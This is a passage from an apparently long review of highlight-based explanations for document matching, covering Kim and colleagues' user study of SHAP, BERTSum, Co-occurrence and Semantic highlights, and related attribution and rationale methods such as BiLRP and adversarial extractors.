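A more serious problem was that the model marked passages as evidence even when the document contained none. If a paper had nothing to do with technology for social interaction, the model marked the closest passage it could find, which could mislead the reader. This is expected when a model is trained only on documents that contain the answer, because it gets no examples where the correct output is nothing.

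Ramírez and colleagues suggest two better outputs. If the paper clearly has a different focus, the software could highlight that focus as a counter-argument. For example, highlighting "participants aged 9 to 11" would immediately answer the question about older adults. If the document doesn't address the question, the software should report that the question is unanswerable, perhaps by highlighting nothing. An explicit message would probably be better than a blank page, which the reader could mistake for a fault.

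Span extraction can return no passage if the model also scores the option "no answer". The software then shows a span only if its score exceeds the "no answer" score by some margin. A wider margin hides more false evidence but also more real evidence, so the developer needs examples of both to set the margin.

The top-three rule in the Co-occurrence and Semantic methods has the same defect as the span extractor. It marks three sentences for every summary sentence in every article, including the two articles that never mention the rivers. The most useful message for those two would be "no passage about river levels", because that absence rules them out. Instead, the software highlights the three nearest sentences in yellow, and the reader has to notice that they are about something else. A paler shade gives some warning of this but is unreliable.

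In another question from the experiment, the summary begins with the news that the head of the United Nations Relief and Works Agency will visit Yarmouk, a refugee camp in Syria, on Saturday. The right article reports the visit in its first sentence, which has a ROUGE-L F1 of 24/42, or 0.57, against the summary sentence. A wrong article doesn't mention the visit, but one of its sentences reports a statement by the agency, and the agency's long name is enough for an F1 of 14/37, or 0.38.

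In the Yarmouk question, the darker shade would lead the reader to the right article. But the false match there has a ROUGE-L score of 0.38, well above the 0.21 for the true match about the rivers of Calbuco, so no fixed threshold could remove the false match and keep the true one. Embeddings may separate such cases better because they depend less on long names, but a developer would need to test this on real examples.

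### Newer parts for the same procedure

The experiment Kim and colleagues published in 2023 used mostly older components, including ROUGE-L from 2004 and Sentence-BERT and BERTSum from 2019. Any of them can be replaced, because the procedure only needs some way to score a passage against a question. R2P2 already works with any language model that produces embeddings, and its developers chose Specter2, a model for scientific papers.

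Older components such as ROUGE-L and BERT embeddings are also still in use. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026) scores summaries of health conversations with ROUGE-L and calls it a standard metric. *Efficient Extractive Text Summarization for Online News Articles Using Machine Learning* (2025) uses BERT embeddings to decide which sentences belong in a summary. It also uses each sentence's position and some information about the whole document, but it doesn't use a question from a reader.

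The larger change since 2023 is that a general language model can now read the summary and a full article together, quote the passages that bear on each claim, and report when there are none. It doesn't have to compress each sentence in isolation, and it can follow instructions about what counts as relevant. It can also misquote, so the software should check that each quoted passage appears in the document before highlighting it. When a language model marks evidence for its own answer, the reader also has to judge whether that evidence supports the answer.

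Other designs let the reader choose which text to match. In R2P2, the editor can pick one sentence from the submission and see which sentences in a reviewer's paper are closest to it, since colouring every match in several long documents would make them hard to read. Wehnert describes LUMI, a similar tool for lawyers. The lawyer selects part of a query, and LUMI marks the best-matching part of a retrieved legal article and shows a similarity score. Either tool can reveal a passage that a fixed display would miss, provided the reader knows what to select.

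### Is this an explanation at all?

Neither the Co-occurrence nor the Semantic method explains the affinity score. The score came from DistilBART, a model trained to summarise news, which produced one embedding for the summary and one for the whole article. The Semantic method used a different, small embedding model, and the Co-occurrence method used no neural network to measure similarity. If Kim and colleagues had replaced every affinity score with a random number, the task-specific highlights would have stayed the same. The methods can therefore highlight a passage that had no effect on the score and miss one that raised it a lot.

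Using the same model to score abstracts and to compare sentences, as R2P2 does, doesn't fix this. The score for two whole abstracts isn't a sum of the sentence similarities, so two closely matching sentences may have contributed little to it.

A critic can reasonably object that these highlights are not explanations. An explanation of a model has to be faithful to it, and these highlights would stay the same if the model were replaced with a random number generator. This matters in practice because a reader who sees a high affinity score next to dark yellow sentences will easily assume that the sentences produced the score. If a job applicant asked why matching software had ranked her last, these highlights would give her an answer that could be entirely wrong.

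An editor or a volunteer in the experiment had to choose a document, and the highlights helped them choose more accurately. They never asked why the model gave its score. *What Did I Say Again?* (Schott, Hienert and Papenmeier, 2024) describes an earlier distinction from research on recommender systems between justification, which gives a reason why an item suits the user, and transparency, which tells the user how the system works. The river sentence justifies choosing the right Calbuco article, regardless of how the matching model arrived at its score.

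The critic is right to object to the word "explanation", at least when it means an explanation of the model's output. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by calling all their highlights "assistive information". But readers can still use the highlights to make a decision. The highlights pass Fok and Weld's test, because the reader can check the marked passage against the claim. Kim and colleagues also point out that when the model scores the wrong document higher, an accurate explanation of that score gives the reader reasons for the wrong choice.

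A highlight can both mark what matters to the user and accurately describe how the system made its choice, depending on how the system chooses. Schott and colleagues built a shopping assistant that asks customers what they want in a laptop, turns their replies into filters and recommends a model that passes them. If a customer asks for something "rather small", the assistant highlights the screen size on the product page and adds that it searched for 15 inches or less. This highlight does both because the filter used the screen size. In a study with 135 people, participants found the assistant more transparent when it showed both highlights and such sentences than when it showed neither.

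Document matchers rarely work by such simple rules, but some designs come closer. Jha, Rakesh and colleagues built CoLDE, a model for matching long documents such as patents. It also produces similarity scores for smaller chunks of text, which they offer as a way to interpret the match. A developer could go further by building a matcher that first selects a few sentences and then computes the score from those alone. The reader would then know that the unmarked text did not directly affect the final score, although the selection step would still need an explanation.

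For the simpler methods, much of the confusion comes from the label on the screen. Kim and colleagues' yellow highlights could accurately be labelled "Closest passages to the third sentence of the summary", but it would be false to label the same highlights "Why this article got its score".

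## Which kind of highlight helped people more in a direct comparison?

Kim and colleagues had people do the matching task with each kind of highlight and with none. On the hard questions, people with the Semantic highlights chose the right article 58.6% of the time, compared with 46.6% for people without highlights and 35.2% for people with SHAP highlights, barely better than guessing among three articles. The study was preregistered: the researchers published their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't fit them to the results.

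### Five groups and sixteen questions

The researchers recruited 275 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the 271 who passed two attention checks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. All five groups saw the summary, the three articles and the affinity scores. The control group saw only these, while each of the other four also saw highlights from one method (SHAP, BERTSum, Co-occurrence or Semantic).

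Participants first read what the highlights meant and how they might use them, then practised on two questions that came with the right answer and the reason for it. They then saw 16 questions, 4 easy and 12 hard, in random order. The page moved on after three minutes whether or not they had answered.

The base pay was $3.15, or about 20 cents a question. A correct answer earned a bonus of 50% of the question's base pay within 30 seconds, 40% within 60, 30% within 90 and 20% within 120. Slower answers and wrong answers earned no bonus. These terms did little to encourage careful reading. On a hard question, a random guess within 30 seconds would earn an average bonus of 0.5 × 1/3, or 17% of the base pay. Someone with the control group's average accuracy and time would earn 0.4 × 0.466, or 19%, which is less than half a cent more. Every group had the same terms, so the bonuses alone can't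 explain the differences between groups, but they may have made people quicker to give up on a confusing display.

The time limit also ruled out a full reading. The three articles about the Yarmouk refugee camp total roughly 1,000 words. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 272 words take about a minute to read, so these articles would take nearly four minutes. The control group spent an average of 42 seconds on a hard question. Participants must have skimmed, so a highlight could help or harm them by drawing their eyes to some sentences and away from others.

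### What made a question hard

Kim and colleagues sorted the questions by hand into easy and hard. In an easy question, the three articles cover different topics or events, and readers can usually tell them apart at a glance. In a hard question, the articles share a topic and differ only in small details. Some hard summaries, like the Calbuco summary, originally fitted more than one article, so the researchers added a detail to each that only the right article contained.

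The affinity scores are much closer together in the hard questions. In the Yarmouk question, for example, they are 0.75, 0.73 and 0.72. The right article has the highest score there, but this was true of only 33.3% of the hard questions, compared with all of the easy ones. Always choosing the article with the highest score would therefore work no better on the hard questions than guessing at random among the three articles.

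### Why SHAP stood in for attribution

Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to compare types of information, so they chose one method, SHAP, to represent attribution. They also considered integrated gradients and a simpler related method, input × gradient, which multiplies each input value by how strongly the output responds to it. They measured how far each method's scores for the articles' tokens were from random scores, using the earth mover's distance, the amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance was 0.82 for SHAP and 0.64 for each of the other two. They also looked at the highlights and found those from the other two methods less meaningful.

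This was a sensible way to avoid a method whose output is mostly noise, but a method can be far from random and still give its highest scores to words that don't help the reader. The distance from random gives no reason to think that SHAP was the best attribution method for this task, so the result applies to SHAP and doesn't show how integrated gradients would have done.

### Accuracy and speed

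| Group | Right answers, hard questions | Difference from control | Time, hard | Time, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 46.6% | – | 41.7 s | 34.4 s |
| SHAP | 35.2% | worse, p = 0.001599 | below control | below control |
| BERTSum | 36.7% | worse, p = 0.0056 | 48.9 s | 36.0 s |
| Co-occurrence | above control | better, p = 0.002997 | below control | below control |
| Semantic | 58.6% | better, p = 0.002997 | 32.9 s | 26.6 s |

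The average participant answered about 7.0 of 12 hard questions correctly with Semantic highlights, 5.6 with no highlights, 4.4 with BERTSum and 4.2 with SHAP, compared with the 4 expected from guessing.

The p-values come from permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Kim and colleagues corrected for four comparisons, and the reported values appear to include the correction, since a raw value of 0.0004 becomes 0.001599 when corrected for four tests. Chance is unlikely to explain any of the four differences.

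The sizes of the differences are less certain. The researchers planned for 55 people per group to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points. With the spread of scores they assumed, each gap has a margin of plus or minus 7 or 8 points, so the harm from SHAP on these questions could be as small as 4 points or as large as 19. None of the tests compares Semantic with SHAP directly, but the gap between them is 23.4 points, about six times its standard error, so another test would hardly change the conclusion. The tests also treat the questions as fixed. Other people answering the same questions should show much the same pattern, but a new set of hard questions could produce larger or smaller gaps.

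The Semantic group was about 20% faster than the control group and more accurate. The SHAP group was also faster than the control group, but less accurate. The BERTSum group did worst overall, taking 17% longer on hard questions and getting fewer right. The slowdown is unexpected because a summariser is meant to reduce reading. Perhaps people read the highlighted sentences, found the same story in all three articles, and had to start again. Kim and colleagues report no significance tests for the times.

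On the easy questions, all five groups scored slightly below the 100% they could have reached by following the affinity scores, and their confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The researchers left these questions out of the preregistered tests because including them would have required a much larger sample. Each person answered only four easy questions, and most answers were right, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference between the groups.

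They suggest that software might first judge how hard a question is and then decide whether to show highlights. A small gap between the top affinity scores could indicate a hard question. This may not be worth the trouble, since the Semantic group was also about eight seconds faster on easy questions, with no apparent loss of accuracy. Hiding SHAP or BERTSum highlights on hard questions would make more sense.

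### What participants thought of the highlights

In a short questionnaire at the end, most people in every highlight group, including SHAP and BERTSum, said the highlights had been helpful. Asking users whether they liked the four displays would not have revealed that two of them lowered accuracy.

The favourable answers are not very surprising. Nobody in the SHAP group had tried the hard questions without SHAP, so they had nothing to compare it with, and few could have known how many answers they got wrong. They had also just read instructions on how to use the highlights.

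Two other questions separated the groups better. A majority in the BERTSum, Co-occurrence and Semantic groups said the highlights were the information that had helped most, while the SHAP group showed no clear preference. The SHAP group also agreed most strongly that there were too many highlights. These answers fit the SHAP group's poor results. But the BERTSum group did almost as badly, and most of its members still said the highlights had helped most, so asking more specific questions isn't a reliable way to detect a harmful display either.

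### What the SHAP group was doing

Kim and colleagues suggest that SHAP confused people on hard questions because it made the model's mistakes seem justified. This is a plausible explanation of over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, but the 35.2% is equally consistent with other explanations.

Suppose each participant either finds the right article from its details or guesses. If they find it on a share k of the hard questions, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/3. The control group's accuracy of 46.6% then gives k = 0.20, the Semantic group's 58.6% gives 0.38, and the SHAP group's 35.2% gives 0.03. On this reading, SHAP highlights almost stopped people from finding the deciding passage. However, the formula also holds if people fall back on the top affinity score instead of guessing, since that score is right a third of the time too. SHAP readers may also have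 found the right article more than 3% of the time, with misleading colours pulling them below chance on the other questions.

Participants' individual choices could show whether they followed the score or guessed. If the top score is on the right article in 4 of 12 hard questions, a participant who follows the score gets those 4 right and the other 8 wrong, while one who guesses gets a third of each set right on average, which is also 4 in total. The published averages combine the two sets, so they can't distinguish following the score from guessing. The SHAP group is unlikely to have clicked randomly throughout, because it did about as well as the others on easy questions. Participants could still have given up on the hard ones, which would be consistent with their faster times.

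How to improve the display depends on the cause. Removing the affinity scores might help if SHAP made people trust wrong scores, but showing fewer colours might be enough if they were only clutter.

### Many differences at once

The four kinds of highlight differed in more than the method that chose the words.

| Highlight | Unit | Amount per article | Colours | Linked to a summary sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
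| SHAP | Token | Any number of tokens | Cyan and pink, in shades | No |
| BERTSum | Sentence | 3 sentences | One solid colour | No |
| Co-occurrence and Semantic | Sentence, with matching phrases | Up to 9 sentences for a 3-sentence summary | One colour per summary sentence, in shades | Yes |

Any of these differences could have affected accuracy. The link to the summary seems especially important because it let people check the claims one by one, while the SHAP group had to work out which claim, if any, each coloured word related to.

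The BERTSum group's accuracy was close to the SHAP group's, even though BERTSum highlighted tidy, sparse sentences. Such highlights were therefore not enough to make people accurate, and scattered tokens or too much colour are unlikely to fully explain SHAP's result. Neither BERTSum nor SHAP chose passages by comparing them with the individual claims in the summary. The two methods that did so both helped, even though one counted shared words and the other compared embeddings. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of passages mattered, but those two methods also shared the colour-coded layout, so the experiment can't separate the effects of passage choice and layout.

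The study also lacked a group with random highlights, and evidence from another task suggests it needed one. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlights from LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and highlights on random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10), so the intervals overlap. Evidently, some of a highlight's effect can come from its mere presence. In the matching task, people shown random highlights might have done as badly as the SHAP group. That would mean the harm came from distraction rather than from anything specific to attribution.

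### A task that suits sentence matching

The researchers built the hard questions in a way that gave the task-specific methods an advantage. When they edited a summary, they added a fact from one article, so the right article was certain to contain a closely matching passage. A method that looks for the passage closest to each summary sentence is well placed to find it. In real matching tasks, there is often no such passage. A reviewer may be the best judge of a paper because of a general skill that no sentence in their abstracts mentions, and several reviewers may be equally suitable. Kim and colleagues recognise this and propose versions of the task with several right answers or none.

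The edits were still reasonable, since a question with three right answers can't measure accuracy. The researchers also needed a tool built around the reader's task to test whether it beats a general one. The experiment shows that highlights can help when the right choice depends on a specific passage and the software searches for that passage. It is much less informative about decisions that depend on an overall impression of a document.

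The experiment also tested SHAP under poor conditions. The researchers ran the library with its default settings and showed the untrimmed output to readers, most of whom had probably never seen an attribution display. They accept that some processing might have made the output more useful, and they leave open how the amount of highlighting affects readers. The matching model, DistilBART, dates from 2020 and did no better than chance at ranking the right article first on the hard questions. A better model would probably have to use the details that separate the articles, and SHAP would then be more likely to highlight them. Testing SHAP on a failing model is a fair test of many working systems, because people most need help when the model's ranking is poor, but it is a bad basis for predicting how SHAP would do with a strong matcher.

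The researchers ask for further experiments before anyone applies their methods in areas such as hiring. They also warn that the highlights can be wrong and say that a highlight should never be the only justification for a match.

### A smaller comparison with the opposite result

Two years earlier, the results of a pilot study at the information company Thomson Reuters had favoured highlights taken from the model. In *Towards Explainable AI*, Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) worked with two experienced legal editors, both trained lawyers, whose job was to check and correct machine-written summaries of the allegations in court cases. They did this using the full case documents, which averaged about 15 pages.

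In one round, the software shaded the document by the summarising model's attention weights. The median time per case was 83 seconds with these highlights and 148 without, and the median saving was 37% (p = 0.0018). In another round, three weeks later, the software marked the sentences whose wording overlapped most with the summary, a method similar to Co-occurrence. The median time was 118 seconds with these highlights and 120 without, and the median saving was practically zero.

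The editors' comments help explain the difference. The editors had to check that the summary was correct and left out nothing important. The overlap highlights marked only the likely source of what was already in the summary, and when a marked sentence looked wrong, the editors spent time checking it. The attention highlights covered much more of the document, in shades of blue. The darkest parts usually matched the summary, while the paler parts often contained details that the editors wanted to add. One editor also felt reassured that the model had processed the whole case. The editors therefore welcomed extensive highlighting, although the SHAP group in the matching task had complained about it.

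This result fits the idea that a highlight helps when it marks what the reader is looking for, and it counts against any simple rule that text matching beats highlights taken from a model. The summarising model had learned to find allegations from 800,000 cases with editor-written summaries, and these two editors were also looking for allegations. Its attention was therefore a reasonable guide for them, while overlap with the existing summary showed them only part of what they needed.

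The pilot is weak evidence, though. It had two participants and 22 cases per condition, and nobody measured the quality of the edited summaries. Editing speed also varied a lot between rounds. One editor's median time was 73 seconds with attention highlights in the first round and 72 seconds with no highlights in the second. Familiarity with the tool or easier cases could have produced a change as large as the one Norkute and colleagues attribute to the highlights.

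### A cleaner experiment

A better comparison would change the content of the highlights while keeping their appearance the same. SHAP values can be added together, so one group could see the sentences with the highest total values. A second group would see the same number of sentences chosen by the Semantic method, and a third would see the same number chosen at random. All three groups would see highlights in a single colour. A fourth group would see the Semantic sentences with one colour per summary sentence, and a fifth would be a control group. At 55 people per group, the study would need 275 participants, the number Kim and colleagues recruited.

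If people did better with the Semantic sentences than with the SHAP sentences, their content would explain the difference. If the SHAP sentences did no better than random ones, attribution would have added nothing for this decision. Comparing the two Semantic groups would show how much the colour coding contributes. Detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10 would take about four times as many people, or 1,100 in all.

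Researchers should test the unit of highlighting separately, since summing over sentences removes the word-level detail that SHAP users may want. They could use the tool that Boyle and colleagues built, which computes attributions for groups of words that a person has chosen. They should also record whether each choice matched the top affinity score, and hide the scores from some participants, to learn whether attribution highlights make people follow a wrong ranking. Some of the questions should be ones that no single sentence can settle.

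### Follow-ups since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a replication by late 2026. Kim's list of publications, as of October 2025, has no later study of this kind. The 2023 paper proposed a controlled study of R2P2, the tool for journal editors, using a dataset in which researchers rated their own expertise on papers they had read. It listed the expected difficulties as the cost of recruiting experts and comparing ratings from people who use a scale differently.

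Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues came close to a partial replication. They asked people with legal training to check statements against contracts, and attribution highlights did not consistently help. In a footnote, they suggest but do not test a stronger baseline, highlights based on the words that the statement and the contract share, which is essentially the Co-occurrence method.

*Harnessing PubMed User Query Logs for Post Hoc Explanations* (2024) describes another task-specific highlighter, a model that marks the most relevant part of a similar article's title on PubMed, a search engine for medical research. The model was trained on 5.6 million pairs of articles that users had clicked on together, and scored an F1 of 91.7%, compared with 64.9% for GPT-4, then a leading language model. Participants in the user study preferred its highlights for their balance of brevity and completeness.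 Given the questionnaire results in the matching study, this preference can't count as evidence that the highlights lead to better decisions.

Some researchers have worked on the matching rather than the highlights. *Beyond Paper-to-Paper* (2026) argues that a single similarity score misses what people consider when they assign reviewers, and explicitly assesses topics, methods and area of application. *Who Is a Better Matchmaker?*, by Xi, Pi and colleagues, compares how well people and an algorithm assign judges to entries in a Harvard startup competition. Better matching could leave fewer cases for a person to resolve, but those would probably be the close ones, where highlights mattered most in the experiment.

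Developers still offer SHAP highlights to people who review documents. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) combines SHAP, LIME and keyword matches to mark evidence for a document's classification, then uses a small language model to turn the evidence into a written justification. Its developers demonstrated the highlighting on ten documents and acknowledge that they have not measured whether the written explanations are useful to reviewers.

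## Why can attribution leave the deciding passage unmarked?

When Kim and colleagues applied SHAP to the correct Calbuco article, the sentence about the rising river got no visible highlight, even though only that sentence separates the article from its two rivals. SHAP may not have malfunctioned, because it can leave the deciding passage unmarked even when it works as designed. This can happen for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

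### When the model barely uses the passage

The matching model turned each article into a single embedding and compared it with the summary's embedding. One sentence has little influence on such a comparison. A simplified matcher might score each of an article's 30 sentences against the summary and average the results. If 29 sentences score 0.75 and the river sentence scores 0.95, the article gets 0.757, compared with 0.750 without the river sentence. The real model also has to fit the whole article into one list of numbers, though it doesn't take a plain average.

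If the matcher gives the deciding passage little weight, a faithful explanation has to leave it unmarked, so a better attribution method wouldn't solve the problem. The developer would need a different matcher or a highlight that doesn't depend on the matcher.

Attribution is likely to leave the deciding passage unmarked often, because people tend to get involved when the model's scores are close, as they were in the hard questions and are for the reviewers at the top of an editor's list. When two documents score almost the same, either the deciding passage had little effect on the score or something else offset its effect.

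The published picture of the Calbuco highlights isn't enough to show that this was the cause there. To find out, someone would have to delete the river sentence and score the article again.

### Each article explained alone

Now suppose the model does use the deciding fact. Let an article's score be the share of the summary's three facts it contains. The right article has all three and scores 1. A rival reports the two eruptions and the red alert but not the rivers, so it scores 2/3. In each article, revealing one of these facts adds 1/3 to the score whatever else is visible, so every fact present has a SHAP value of 1/3.

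| Fact | Value in the right article | Value in the rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eruptions | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red alert | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rising rivers | 1/3 | 0 (absent) | 1/3 |

The river fact accounts for the entire gap between the two scores, but in the correct article it has the same colour as the other two facts, and in the rival article it doesn't appear at all. A reader could still work out the answer by comparing the two displays and noticing what is missing from one of them, but that comparison is most of the work the highlights were meant to save.

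Repeating the deciding fact makes its highlighting even paler. Suppose the right article mentions the rivers in three places, and any one of them is enough for the fact to count. The mention that the software reveals first gets the whole 1/3, and the other two get nothing. Each mention comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a value of 1/9. The article now emphasizes the rivers most, but each river passage is only a third as dark as the passage about the red alert.

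The number of words matters in the same way. If the model needs all 20 words of a fact to recognise it, each word gets 1/60. If it needs all three words of a shorter fact, each gets 1/9. A long sentence can therefore contribute as much as a short phrase but look much fainter, unless the software adds up the values over the sentence.

A contrastive attribution would explain the difference between two scores instead of each score separately. In the three-fact example, the last column of the table does this. Real articles state the same fact in different words and places, so software can't just subtract one article's token values from another's. But all the articles share the same summary, so the software could hide sentences of the summary, measure how the gap between the two scores changes, and compute SHAP values for that gap. A three-sentence summary has only eight versions to test, so an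 exact calculation takes little compute. In the example, the sentence about the rivers would get 1/3 and the other two would get zero. The reader would know which claim to check but would still have to find the passage in the article.

In research on search engines, *RankingSHAP* (2024) distinguishes explanations of a single document's score from explanations of a preference between two documents or of a whole ordered list, and notes that there had been little work on the last two. *RankSHAP* (2024) concludes that methods extended from classification and regression are poorly suited to explaining rankings. It proposes requirements specific to rankings, and its method beat the best rival by about 26% on a measure of fidelity across two search datasets. Fidelity here means how well an explanation accounts for the model's ordering, so the result doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone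 choose documents better.

A contrastive explanation also reflects the model's mistakes. When a wrong article scores highest, as happened in most of the hard questions, the explanation shows why that article scored higher, perhaps because it contained more about ash and eruptions. This could warn an alert reader that the ranking rests on something trivial, but it wouldn't lead them to the river sentence if the model had hardly used that sentence.

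### Which words matched which?

An affinity score depends on two texts, but an ordinary attribution highlight gives each word a single number. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that such numbers are not enough to explain similarity models. These models multiply the two texts' embeddings together, so a word in one text affects the score only through its interaction with the other text.

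Suppose a summary contains the words "river" and "alert", an article contains "flood" and "warning", and the score is the sum of the contributions from each pair of words. Two models could both arrive at a score of 0.6 as follows.

| Pair | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| "flood" and "river" | 0.3 | 0 |
| "flood" and "alert" | 0 | 0.3 |
| "warning" and "river" | 0 | 0.3 |
| "warning" and "alert" | 0.3 | 0 |

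The first model has matched the words sensibly and the second has mixed them up. But "flood" and "warning" each contribute 0.3 in total under both models, so a SHAP display of the article would look identical for both. To check the claim about the river, a reader needs to know which coloured words relate to it, and the colours don't show that.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to pairs of tokens. A Siamese encoder is a model that processes two texts separately with the same network and then compares the results, as Sentence-BERT does. Write e for the network and a and b for the two inputs. The score is then

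f(a, b) = e(a) · e(b)

The method starts from a neutral reference text made of padding tokens, and shifts all embeddings so that the reference scores zero against everything. It then moves each input in small steps from the reference to the actual text. At every step it records how strongly each entry of the output embedding responds to each entry of the input. The table of these responses is called a Jacobian, and its average over all the steps is the integrated Jacobian, J. The contribution of entry i of the first text together with entry j of the second is

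Aᵢⱼ = (a − rₐ)ᵢ (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ (b − r_b)ⱼ

where rₐ and r_b are the references. The first and last brackets measure how far each entry has moved from its reference, and the middle one measures how strongly the two entries jointly affect the score. Adding up all the entries that belong to the same two tokens leaves one number per token pair, and these numbers sum to the score. In one example, two sentences about coffee had a similarity of 0.82. The method showed that the model had connected "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, and "coffee" with "coffee".

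The exact version requires replacing cosine similarity with a plain dot product and training the model further, which lowered the best model's correlation with human similarity ratings from 87.6 to 85.9 (on a scale of 100). Opitz and colleagues note that an approximate version works on unmodified models. Accuracy also depends on the layer being measured. For tokens as represented in the ninth layer, 50 steps gave an error of about 0.005 in the best model, but for layers nearer the input, 2,500 steps were not enough. A ninth-layer token already contains information from neighbouring tokens, so a match with "river" at that layer may partly be a match with the words around it.

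BiLRP, another method, extends layer-wise relevance propagation to pairs of tokens. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) adapted it to current language models. BiLRP traces each entry of the embedding separately back to the tokens of each text. For each entry, it multiplies the relevance of every token in one text by that of every token in the other, then adds up the results over all the entries. An embedding with 768 entries needs 1,536 backward passes for a single pair of sentences.

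A test of BiLRP used a model trained to count the nouns that two sentences share, so the correct explanation marks only pairs of identical nouns. BiLRP's agreement with this answer averaged 0.81, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for a comparison of the token embeddings and 0.62 for a simpler method based on second derivatives. The model counted well but not perfectly on new sentences, so some of BiLRP's apparent errors may be the model's own.

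A 45-token summary and an 800-token article produce 36,000 token pairs, which are too many to display clearly, but showing only the strongest pairs can mislead. Möller and colleagues found that the top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but this share varied enormously between examples, partly because many other pairs counted against the match. They needed at least 78% of all pairs to account for the score reliably.

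A developer can avoid some of this by choosing a matcher whose score consists of matches the reader can see. Opitz and colleagues describe ColBERT, a search model that finds each query token's best match in the document and adds up the scores of these matches. The gap between two articles' scores is therefore the sum of the gaps for each query token. If "river" has a good match in one article and only a poor one in the other, the software can show that gap and mark the word that "river" matched. However, ColBERT's representation of each token also includes context from neighbouring tokens, so the marked word may account for only part of the match.

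Möller et al. and Vasileiou and Eberle tested their methods on models, not on readers choosing between documents. Such readers would probably find the whole-sentence links of the task-specific highlights easier to follow. Pair attribution is better for finding out what the model itself matched.

### Explanations trained to be short

SHAP divides credit among repeated pieces of evidence. Other methods select a short extract, called a rationale, and leave the rest unmarked. In the usual design, one network, the generator, selects which words to keep, and a second network, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises long or fragmented extracts. If a comment contains three insults and one is enough to classify it, training favours an extract that contains only one and leaves the other two unmarked.

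Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) point out in *Extractive Adversarial Networks* that a content moderator who sees one insult may judge the comment less harshly than it deserves. They also note that if the platform uses the extract to tell the writer why it removed the comment, the writer may conclude that the rest was acceptable.

Their solution adds a third network, an adversary, which receives only the text that the generator left out and predicts from it whether the comment contains a personal attack. Training penalises the generator whenever this prediction differs from what the adversary would predict with no text at all. The generator can avoid the penalty only by including every insult in the extract.

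The adversary could use the gaps where the generator had removed text, rather than the remaining words, to predict whether a comment contained an attack. Carton and colleagues therefore gave half the comments in each training batch the gaps from another comment, pairing those most likely to contain attacks with those least likely to. After this change, the gaps no longer indicated whether a comment contained an attack.

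Carton and colleagues also changed what the predictor outputs when it sees no text. The default was about 0.5, or an even chance of an attack. They set it to 0.05, since a comment with nothing offensive in it should count as harmless. They suggest that an explanation of "why" is really an explanation of "why not", in that it identifies what separates the case from some alternative, so it helps to choose the alternative deliberately. In the comparison between two articles, the rival article is that alternative.

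Forty students highlighted the personal attacks in 1,089 Wikipedia comments to provide a reference for testing the extracts. About four students highlighted each comment, and their majority vote on each token counted as the correct answer.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original two networks | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| With the new default | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| With the new default and the adversary | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
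| Average student | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The adversary raised recall, the share of attacking words that the extract included, from 0.49 to 0.58 without lowering precision. Accuracy at classifying comments stayed at 95%. LIME, applied to a similar classifier, had a recall of 0.39 and an F1 of 0.33.

The gain was smaller than expected from the theory because the original networks had already included more than they needed. When Carton and colleagues removed one phrase at a time from extracts with several phrases, the training objective improved 65% of the time. The generator apparently kept extra phrases because leaving out a necessary one was heavily penalized. So networks trained to be brief sometimes keep redundant evidence, but a developer can't count on that with another model or task.

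Even a more complete extract covers only one side of the question. In the earlier example of a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, the condemning sentence suggests that there is no attack. That is already the default, so the generator is penalized very little for leaving the sentence out. The adversary therefore helps a moderator see all the evidence for removing the post, but not the sentence that would justify leaving it up.

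A SHAP display can lose repeated evidence too, if the developer hides passages that score below a cut-off. With any cut-off between 1/9 and 1/3, the display for the three-fact article would keep the eruptions and the red alert but drop all three mentions of the rivers. A rationale would probably have kept one of them. Grouping repeated statements before applying the cut-off would fix this, but the software would have to recognise that they state the same fact.

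### Trigger words and missing requirements

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) examined these problems in a toxicity detector. They trained a language model on 20,000 comments from news websites and tested it on another 4,000. It was right 94% of the time, but most comments were harmless. Of the 314 comments it flagged, 118 (38%) were not toxic according to the dataset's labels, and a moderator would have had to catch these errors.

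For the wrongly flagged comments, Dhara and Sheth report that SHAP tended to concentrate on a single trigger, such as a swear word or a political term. One such comment sarcastically said that "Lady" Hillary enjoys looking down on the deplorable masses. To judge it, a moderator has to recognise the sarcasm and decide whether mocking a politician breaks the rules. Both depend on the whole sentence, so highlighting one or two words is little help. Integrated gradients spread the credit more widely, but its highlights were harder to interpret. In a harmless comment, its top three words were "away", "war" and "to".

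Dhara and Sheth present selected cases and don't count how often the pattern occurred. They also sometimes write as though SHAP had misclassified the comment, when the language model did. If the model reacted to one word, SHAP was right to mark it. The cases show that an attribution can miss the context a moderator needs, but they don't show whether SHAP explained the model poorly or accurately explained a poor model.

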